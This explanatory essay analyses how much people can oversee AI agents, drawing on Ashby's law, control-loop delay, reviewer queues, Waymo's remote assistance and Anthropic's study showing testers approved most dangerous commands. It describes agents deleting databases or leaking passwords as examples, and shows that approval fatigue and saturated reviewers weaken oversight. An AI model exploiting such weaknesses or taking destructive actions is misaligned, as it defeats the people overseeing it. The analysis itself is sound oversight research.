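A person who answers a permission prompt with yes or no conveys at most one bit per prompt, and can answer only as many prompts in an hour as they have time to review. Regulation depends as much on the information the person receives as on the actions they can take. An overseer with fifty possible interventions and a single warning light knows that something is wrong but not which intervention to choose. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the agents themselves, which are limited by the range of situations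 they can tell apart or the range of actions they can take, whichever is smaller. They add that an agent with a few tools it can combine freely may have more variety than one with many tools it can use only in fixed ways. The same is presumably true of an overseer's tools.

### Amplifying and reducing variety

Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist who applied Ashby's law to managing organisations, offered two remedies for a regulator with too little variety. Managers can amplify the regulator's variety or attenuate (reduce) the variety of what it regulates. The company in the example could amplify its overseer's variety with more staff, or with scripts that carry out a complicated repair when given a single command. It could attenuate the agents' variety by giving them fewer permissions.

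*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies Beer's remedies to human oversight. Its means of amplification include automated triage, summaries and a rule that only exceptions reach a person. These may help, but a summary reduces only what the person has to read, and the agents can still fail in 16 ways. If the summary omits the detail that distinguishes two failures, the overseer can no longer respond to them differently and so can regulate less. By contrast, giving the agents credentials that don't allow deletion removes one kind of failure altogether.

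A person can also control a result while leaving the disturbances to a regulator. Ashby added a controller, C, to his game, whom the regulator, R, must obey. If R can force any outcome against every disturbance, C has complete control by naming a, b or c. C needs only enough variety to choose a target, because R deals with the disturbances. Ideally, a person over the loop of an AI agent is in the same position as someone setting a thermostat.

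The ideal requires an agent that handles disturbances almost perfectly and pursues its given target. If the agent itself causes disturbances, as when it deletes a volume nobody mentioned, something else has to regulate it. The person who sets the target may not be able to regulate the agent alone. Ashby argued that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, often described as total, was only that of one man. He left the claim to be tested later, and valued it mainly for being exact. A dictator can set targets for millions of people, but can personally counter only as many disturbances as any one person can.

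### Four conditions for being in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat requisite variety as one condition among four. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and hold that it requires the following:

- Setting goals. A person or organisation must be able to choose goals and replace them when circumstances change. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked route to the airport may lose the whole holiday.
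- A working loop. The system that pursues the goals must sense, decide and intervene. A political party that plans its campaign on polls from before a scandal has a faulty sensor.
- Requisite variety. The system needs enough capacity for the disturbances it will meet. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year.
- Aligned sub-goals. The parts of the system must pursue goals that serve the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who mean to arrive on time, but it does not need them to care about its market share.

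On this account, how much a person can regulate depends on the variety of the whole system they use, including machines and other people. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do in operation). A clerk who can sign or reject forms, but signs every one without reading it, has two intrinsic responses and one effective response. In Ashby's table, if a regulator always makes the same move, the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances. An organisation chart that lists an overseer's powers can therefore greatly overstate how much the overseer regulates.

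The conditions can also conflict. An agent with more freedom can deal with more disturbances, but it also has more ways to work against the company. Chin and colleagues observe that rules which enforce alignment usually reduce effective variety, which is a drawback of attenuation. For example, an agent that cannot delete anything will not destroy a database, but it cannot clear a disk that is about to fill up either.

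Nobody has absolute control in this sense, since plans fail, feedback loops break down and no system can counter every possible disturbance. But people can keep control at one level after giving it up at another. In Chin and colleagues' example, a shepherd with a dog moves a flock without directing each sheep. A company might likewise control its customer database although nobody approves individual commands. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply. The framework is conceptual and doesn't specify how reliable control must be. Under this framework, an overseer who lacks variety loses control only if nothing else in the system makes up for it.

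### Must unaided oversight fail?

Telukunta and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". They reason that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while the variety of a human mind stays fixed, so the person must eventually fall behind.

The number of possible action sequences and interactions grows fast. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion, so identifying one takes about 43 bits. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and 100 agents form 4,950. Telukunta and colleagues see a paradox for companies that automate deployment: the easier it becomes to add agents, the sooner there are too many for people to oversee.

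The formula they give for the limit does not establish it, however. It requires that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H is entropy, the average information in bits. A is the agents' behaviour and O is what the oversight system does. H(A | O) is the uncertainty about A that remains once O is known. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share. Two variables cannot share more information than either one contains, so the inequality holds for every overseer. If an overseer approves everything, O never varies and H(O) is 0. Knowing O then reveals nothing about the agents, so H(A | O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is also 0. Even an overseer this negligent satisfies the inequality, so the inequality cannot show that oversight fails.

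Their other formula can fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from triage, summaries and other aids, and the condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. For a person with no aids, G is 1, and the condition resembles a common version of Ashby's law, which Wang and colleagues also use. In that version, a regulator needs at least as much variety as its environment for complete control. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), reject it as a general rule because it leaves out K, the buffering. Their example is a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements.

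Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, also questioned the law itself, calling it "a limited tautology" that applies in some situations. He warned that treating it as an empirical truth could lead designers to miss good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, because it concerns only which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. Whether a particular workplace resembles the table is a question of fact. Ashby excluded tables in which a column repeats an outcome because they make the regulator's task too easy to be interesting, but some human oversight may be easy in this way.

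In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta and colleagues classified published failures, software tools and company deployments. They found, for example, that 82% of documented agent failures in production involved more than one of the framework's four layers, which is a good reason to look beyond single agents. But these studies did not measure how many failures an unaided person catches, so they do not settle how much a human overseer can regulate.

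### What a stop button covers

Ten trillion sequences of actions produce fewer than ten trillion kinds of harm, because some differences between them, such as which of two files an agent reads first, usually don't matter to anyone. Ashby also counted regulation as successful if the outcome fell anywhere within an acceptable set. In one of his exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. The first drinks sherry or wine, the second gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry, which is enough because sherry suits the first and third guests and gin suits the second.

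A stop button goes further, since it can produce the same outcome for a great many failures. For the agent that splits customers' names into two columns, a table might look like this:

| What the agent is doing | Let it run | Stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the names correctly | Task finished | Task unfinished |
| About to write to the wrong table | Records corrupted | Task unfinished |
| Repeating a failed command endlessly | Bill for computing grows | Task unfinished |
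| About to delete a storage volume | Data lost | Task unfinished |
| Has already sent a password to an outside site | Accounts exposed | Accounts exposed, task unfinished |

The right-hand column contains the same outcome four times, which breaks the condition behind the law. If the company can accept an unfinished task, an overseer with two responses can prevent the harm in the second, third and fourth rows, and could still do so with the same two responses if a thousand similar rows were added. Telukunta and colleagues themselves recommend such a device, a circuit breaker that shuts down and isolates any agent that breaks a set rule. Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with a general requirement that the overseer's variety match the agents'.

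The harder part is recognising when to stop an action. The overseer's signal itself carries little information. If one action in 100 is harmful, indicating which ones takes about 0.08 bits per action on average. But to judge a change to a database column, for example, the overseer may need to know which programs read the column, whether the backups work and what the customer asked for. Ashby's law does not measure the effort of finding this out.

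An overseer could avoid the effort by stopping everything, but then no work gets done. When most actions are harmless, even a moderately cautious overseer can block more harmless actions than harmful ones. If ten out of 1,000 actions are harmful, an overseer who wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones will block about 50 of them and catch at most ten harmful ones. Stopping can also leave things in a harmful state. If the agent has converted half of the names, software that expects either format may fail on the table, and stopping the agent does nothing about the password in the last row.

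Telukunta and colleagues describe a scenario in which protective shutdowns cause the damage. An agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for stolen credentials and records the supposed theft in a memory it shares with other agents. Those agents respond by locking accounts and quarantining devices, and the human staff receive thousands of plausible alerts. Telukunta and colleagues combined failures that had occurred separately, so the scenario illustrates what could happen, not how often it does. Each lockout is the kind of cautious response that an overseer with only a stop button would give.

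One response can therefore cover many failures if the stopped state is safe, the overseer recognises the danger and the stop takes effect in time. Engineers can make the stopped state safer. Many databases, for example, can group commands into a transaction, which leaves the data unchanged unless every command succeeds. A stop halfway through then leaves an unfinished task instead of a half-converted table. This buffering makes an overseer with two responses far more useful.

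But stopping the agents leaves the task unfinished. If only finished tasks are acceptable, that is a failure, and the overseer again needs different responses for different problems. Under the definition Chin and colleagues propose, a person who can only stop the agents is not in control of the goal the agents were meant to achieve. The claim in *The CASE Framework* is more convincing when one person has to repair the varied mistakes of a large group of agents.

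### Whether an overseer needs a model of the machine

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem that is correct under its assumptions but proves much less than the title suggests. Telukunta and colleagues and Chin and colleagues both cite the theorem, which appears to support the intuition that people must understand a machine to oversee it.

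In Conant and Ashby's proof, the system is in some state S, which varies with fixed probabilities. The regulator's response R may depend on S, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that outcomes are as predictable as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, which makes R a function of S.

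To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome x and sometimes one that leads to outcome y. If it always chose whichever outcome is more common overall, Z would become more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses used in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among those responses at random has no benefit, and the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

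Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense of the word, and called these regulators unnecessarily complex. Their sense is also very weak. As Harwood explains in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a regulator that responds the same way to every state can qualify. For example, if stopping an agent always leaves its task unfinished, an overseer who presses the stop button at every action makes the outcome perfectly predictable, and so counts as a "model" of agents they know nothing about. A predictable outcome can also be bad. Harwood repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 °F (177 °C).

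The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, which human overseers never do. John Wentworth pointed this out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and worked out conditions under which a regulator must store a model, meaning probabilities for the possible states of the system. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive information in stages, and have a reason to store as little of it as possible. It must also face many different problems depending on the later information, varied enough that any difference in those probabilities would matter to at least one of them.

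An administrator is in a similar position, learning over several months how the company's databases depend on one another without knowing which requests will later need a decision. The administrator therefore has to remember anything that might be relevant to any of them. The result does not prove anything about human overseers, because people do not decide optimally or store the least possible information, but it does suggest that understanding becomes more valuable as the range of decisions widens.

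Other researchers have replaced the theorem or set it aside. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that the system updates as signals arrive. Their theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The beliefs may be trivial, which explains how simple robots can perform tasks with no apparent model, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the 1970 paper as an inspiration but its premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The case for training overseers to understand AI systems therefore has to rest on evidence about people.

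In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby also make a less famous distinction that is of more practical use, between regulators that respond to an error and regulators that respond to its cause. A cow's brain contains a centre that generates heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Normally the cow's skin senses cold air and its body starts to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. An overseer who reads a command before it runs can act on the cause, but one who learns of it from a damaged database can act only on the error, when some of the damage may already be permanent.

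## Delay, speed and the cost of waiting for a person

An overseer who knows the right response still has to apply it in time. Latency is the time between an event and when a correction to it takes effect. In a loop that includes a person, the person usually accounts for most of the latency. During that time, damage may continue or useful work may be held up. Delay can also turn a correction that would have removed an error into one that enlarges it.

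### How a late correction enlarges an error

Imagine an automatic steering system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. It moves the car sideways, back towards the centre, at a speed proportional to the error. If it acts on measurements that are τ seconds old, the error x changes according to

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the gain. With k = 2 per second, an error of one metre produces a sideways speed of two metres per second.

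The car has been running one metre to the right of the centre when the system comes on. With no delay, it would return smoothly to the centre. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it reaches the centre after half a second, but the system is still responding to old measurements and steers it half a metre to the left of it. Each swing is about half the size of the one before, and the car soon settles.

With a delay of one second, the car is a metre to the left of the centre after one second and 1.5 metres to the left half a second later. The swings then keep growing, nearly doubling with every cycle of just under four seconds, whereas the car would have stayed one metre off if the system had done nothing.

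The two cases lie on either side of a boundary at kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. There the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, and the error swings back and forth for ever without growing or shrinking. Substituting x = cos(kt) confirms this. The left side of the equation becomes −k·sin(kt), and a cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the right side is the same. The loop is stable only if

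kτ < π/2

With k = 2 per second, the loop is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 0.79 seconds. A delay of half a second is therefore tolerable, since the product of k and the delay is 1, but a delay of one second raises the product to 2 and makes the loop unstable.

Because only the product of k and the delay matters, a slow loop can be safe if its corrections are gentle. With a one-second delay, the car would go off the road at k = 2, but halving k to 1 makes the steering stable again. At k = 0.2 the car does not overshoot, but the error takes about four seconds to fall by 60%.

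The same thing can happen over weeks. Suppose a manager sets an AI agent's advertising budget using sales reports that are two weeks old. If the manager tries to close the whole gap between reported and target sales every week, the budget will swing ever more widely between too high and too low. Closing half the gap each week lets it settle. An overseer with old information should therefore make smaller corrections, though most people don't when they see a large error.

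### Pilots as part of the loop

Engineers have studied delay in human control most closely in aircraft. The American engineer Duane McRuer found that pilots adapt to the aircraft they are flying. They anticipate more if it responds sluggishly and smooth their movements if it responds sharply, so pilot and aircraft together behave much the same across many kinds of aircraft.

McRuer's crossover model describes that combined behaviour. It takes its name from the crossover frequency, ω_c, at which pilot and aircraft together pass on an error signal at its original strength. They correct slower fluctuations strongly and faster ones hardly at all. Near the crossover frequency, their combined transfer function, which is an engineer's description of how an output follows an input, is approximately

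ω_c·e^(−τs) / s

This is the steering equation with ω_c in place of k, so the same stability limit applies, and ω_c·τ must be less than π/2.

In laboratory tests, people used a control stick to track an unpredictable signal. The effective delay between an error appearing and the hand moving was about 0.35 seconds when the stick set the speed of the response, and about 0.5 seconds when it set the acceleration, which demands more anticipation. A delay of 0.35 seconds limits ω_c to about 4.5 per second. Any delay in the machinery adds to the person's delay. If the flight computer adds 0.25 seconds, the limit drops to about 2.6 per second, and a pilot who was flying comfortably may now be correcting too hard.

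The result is a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. One occurred on 26 October 1977, when the Space Shuttle prototype Enterprise came in to land in California. NASA later investigated the problem in a simulator. Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*, examined how such delays affect the occurrence of these oscillations and the pilot's accuracy with a Shuttle configuration.

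A pilot caught in an oscillation can make it worse by trying harder to correct it. According to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), in the simplest cases the pilot at first responds to the error, but once the oscillation has fully developed, the pilot may start moving the controls in rhythm with it instead. Easing off or briefly letting go of the stick often ends the oscillation because it lowers the gain.

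The model has uses beyond flight testing. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* presents a system that continuously tracks a pilot's gain and delay, on the idea that changes in them may indicate problems between pilot and machine on the flight deck. But the model applies to people who steer continuously, so the effects of delay have to be worked out differently for someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time.

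### Damage before a stop

When an overseer has to stop a machine that is already doing harm, the damage is

damage = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + intervention time)

If an agent corrupts 50 customer records a second, and its administrator needs 60 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 10 to revoke its access, it will corrupt 50 × 100 = 5,000 records. An automatic alarm that cuts detection to two seconds reduces the total delay to 42 seconds and the damage to 2,100 records. Halving the decision time instead would save only 750 records. Shortening the longest of the three delays, which is often detection, helps most.

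A faster agent does more damage in the same time. If it damaged 500 records a second, the administrator would have to complete all three steps in ten seconds to limit the damage to 5,000 records. These figures illustrate Wiener's point about time scales.

The formula applies only while there is still something left to harm. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so stopping the agent after a minute would have saved no more data than stopping it after an hour.

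How much a delay matters also depends on whether people can reverse the harm. With a good backup, the company may need an hour to restore the records whether there are 500 or 5,000, so stopping the agent a few minutes late does little extra harm. The time until somebody finds and repairs the fault matters more, and a daily review may be enough. But if the agent has been sending the records to an outside site, each second exposes another 50 customers, and nobody can make their data private again.

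When harm is both fast and irreversible, the remaining option is to require a person's approval before the system acts. An action the person correctly refuses then does no damage, however slowly the person works, but every harmless action also has to wait for approval.

### The reviewer as a queue

How long they wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. A reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour needs one minute for each on average. If requests arrive at random moments and some take longer to review than others, they pile up from time to time even though the reviewer can keep up overall. In the standard model of such a queue, with μ for the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ for the number that arrive, the mean time from request to answer is

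1 / (μ − λ)

The model assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and a single reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Mean number of requests in the queue, including the one under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
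| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

When requests increase from 50 to 58 an hour, or by 16%, the time to an answer rises fivefold. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. If 70 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches about 80 requests, or 80 minutes of work, after an eight-hour shift. A company that plans its staffing to keep reviewers always busy will therefore have very long waits.

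A short surge in requests causes long delays when the reviewer has little spare capacity. Suppose a reviewer can handle about 60 requests an hour and 120 arrive in one hour, leaving a backlog of about 60. When arrivals return to 50 an hour, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only ten an hour and needs about six hours to clear it.

Long waits can also turn a company's oversight from preventing errors into mostly inspecting what has already happened, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a change goes ahead unless the reviewer objects within ten minutes, and the reviewer still works through every request in order. At 50 requests an hour, about 19% of changes take effect before anyone has reviewed them. At 58 an hour, about 72% do.

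If work stops until a person answers, the delay makes asking them less worthwhile. In the off-switch example, asking an administrator was worthwhile only if their error rate was below 0.4 − c/10, where c was the loss from asking. If each minute of waiting adds 0.1 to c, then c is 0.6 at 50 requests an hour and 3 at 58. The longer wait alone lowers the error-rate limit from 34% to 10%.

One way to shorten the wait is to stop asking the reviewer about harmless commands. If that removes eight of the 58 hourly requests, the mean time falls from 30 minutes to six. Another is to have reviewers share a queue. Two such reviewers sharing 100 requests an hour answer in about 3.3 minutes on average, compared with six minutes if each has a separate queue of 50. Asking the reviewer to work faster also raises μ, but a hurried reviewer may miss more problems.

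Agents are especially likely to overload this kind of queue because companies can add more of them quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. Agents that share software and data may also encounter the same problem at the same moment, which would violate the model's assumption that arrivals are independent.

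### What faster AI gains if people do not speed up

A fixed amount of human work also limits how much a company gains from faster AI. If people account for a share h of the time a task takes, and the AI does the rest s times as fast as before, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about computers with several processors. The gain cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. The table applies the law to a task that takes an AI 90 minutes to do and a reviewer ten minutes to check.

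| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Reviewer's time | Gain for the whole task | Reviewer's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90 min | 10 min | – | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 9 min | 10 min | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 min | 10 min | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Instant | 0 min | 10 min | 10 times | 100% |

Time spent in the queue limits the speedup too. If each task also waits 20 minutes for the reviewer to become free, even an AI that works instantly makes the process only four times as fast.

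This is why pressure to remove the reviewer grows as AI improves. At first, skipping the review would save 10% of the time. Once the AI is 100 times as fast, it would save 92%, and a competitor that skips the review would finish in under a minute.

Amdahl's law is a weaker argument for autonomy than it looks, however. It limits how quickly a single task finishes when each step has to wait for the last, but an agent can often begin other tasks while one awaits review. The company may therefore still complete many more tasks a day, at least until the reviewer runs out of time. At ten minutes per review, one person can review only six tasks an hour, however fast the AI is. But the company can choose which tasks to review. If only one task in ten needs a person, the average human time drops to one minute per task. Whether the other nine are safe without review depends on the risks of the work,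 which Amdahl's law does not measure.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis divide work between the car and a person by how quickly it must be done. The car steers and brakes by itself in a loop that runs many times a second, and a remote worker answers questions that can wait. Waymo, the largest American operator, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026).

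California's rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant does not drive, but gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can give it revised goals.

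Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and assistants in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If someone abroad tried to drive the car, the video would take a quarter of a second to reach them and the command another quarter to return. Adding the person's own delay of 0.35 seconds brings the total to 0.85 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles (48 km) per hour travels about 11 metres. Under the stability limit, the strongest safe correction would be less than half what it is for a driver in the seat. The half second of transmission hardly matters if the assistant is only answering a question, such as whether a road is closed.

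*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies' answers to the senator's questions about remote assistance. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla stated that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles per hour. That low speed keeps the delay tolerable, because the car moves only about two metres in half a second.

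Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can accept or reject their advice. This works only if requests are rare. If each request took a minute, 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. The real rate is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff help, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the system is to its limit.

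On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

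Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

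Some accounts of the evening overstate the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the figure in the filing is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. The total also includes cars held up in traffic, so not every stop involved a dark signal.

The waiting still did harm. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold because the surge had also overwhelmed the Waymo staff who took these calls.

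Two features of the design combined to cause this. The requests were not independent, because hundreds of cars faced the same question after a single event. And a car that stopped to wait was still in danger, because it was standing in an intersection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the street could depend on which car moved first. Answering requests in the order they arrive would not solve that problem.

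Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the safety of Aurora's driverless trucks should not depend on whether anyone answers. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A late answer is then much less dangerous, provided that the truck can find somewhere to stop.

Waymo's fixes mostly reduced how often its cars request confirmation from a person. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without confirmation, and an alert warns staff of a sudden rise in requests. Its managers also told the city they had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers. In effect, the company decided that for these crossings, human confirmation added more delay than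 safety. The 7,000 successful crossings give that decision some support, though the figure does not separate those a person confirmed from those the cars made alone.

California has since set deadlines for some human responses. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Meeting a 30-second deadline requires spare capacity. If a single operator is on the phone half the time, about half of callers will find the line busy.

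A remote assistant can answer quickly and still be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo and six other companies had assured a senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

The design also depends on the car recognising that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not send a question. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure, and the company paused its driverless freeway rides everywhere. Nusca reports that similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. The regulator's feedback loop is much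 slower than the assistants' loop, and each round of correction here took months.

The overall record still favours keeping people out of the fast loop. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own, and because the cars could get help from people, it does not show how they would perform without that help.

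### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Trading programs on stock exchanges react to one another in thousandths of a second or less, which is too fast for a person to take part in the loop, so exchanges pause trading when prices move sharply. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if, before 3.25 pm, the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any hour ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted the whole market four times in March 2020. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

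A circuit breaker automatically detects the problem and halts trading while people decide what to do. A slow decision therefore doesn't add to the losses from trading, though it leaves investors unable to sell.

Pauses can help even when they are too short for much human thought. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, an automatic rule stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. A pause that short may let a few people act, but it mainly stops programs from reacting to one another and gives new buying orders time to arrive. The episode is good evidence that interrupting a runaway loop helps, but much weaker evidence that human judgement within the loop does.

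A badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the market and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors sped up the fall by rushing to sell before a halt could lock them in. The thresholds were also so close together that the market had little room to settle after the pause.

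A company can put a similar limit on an AI agent, for example by suspending it automatically once it has changed 500 records without approval. The agent that corrupts 50 records a second would then corrupt 500 records instead of the 5,000 in the earlier calculation, however long the administrator took to respond. But a limit on the number of changes would not stop a single command that destroys everything, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's storage volume.

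## What people catch when they approve or monitor AI actions

A permission prompt could stop such a command, but only if the person who sees the prompt refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people refuse. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most of the agent's permission prompts with an automated check.

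### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

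The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reported how often the two disagreed as well, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six (5%) of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So people did worse on the commands where a second check would have been most useful, although six cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

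The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions in a row, would produce this pattern. But it explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

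The rate for developers at work may differ from 13.6%. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the ones in the study. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger.

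Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its announcement does not list the commands or report how many harmless ones the testers refused, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the task was. The programmer Simon Willison was nonetheless persuaded that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, though he pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

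If the 13.6% is roughly right, asking a person has little value. In the earlier example of an agent that wants to delete a database column, acting alone was worth 2 and deferring to a perfect judge was worth 6. A reviewer who approves every good deletion and catches 13.6% of the bad ones makes deferring worth

6 − 4 × 0.864 = 2.54

After 50 prompts, when the reviewer catches only 5%, deferring is worth 2.2. The company would then do better not to ask if the reviewer's time and the delay reduced that value by more than 0.2 per request.

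### Why people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, someone who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99% of them.

The settings users choose are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Many of these users evidently decided the prompts were not worth answering.

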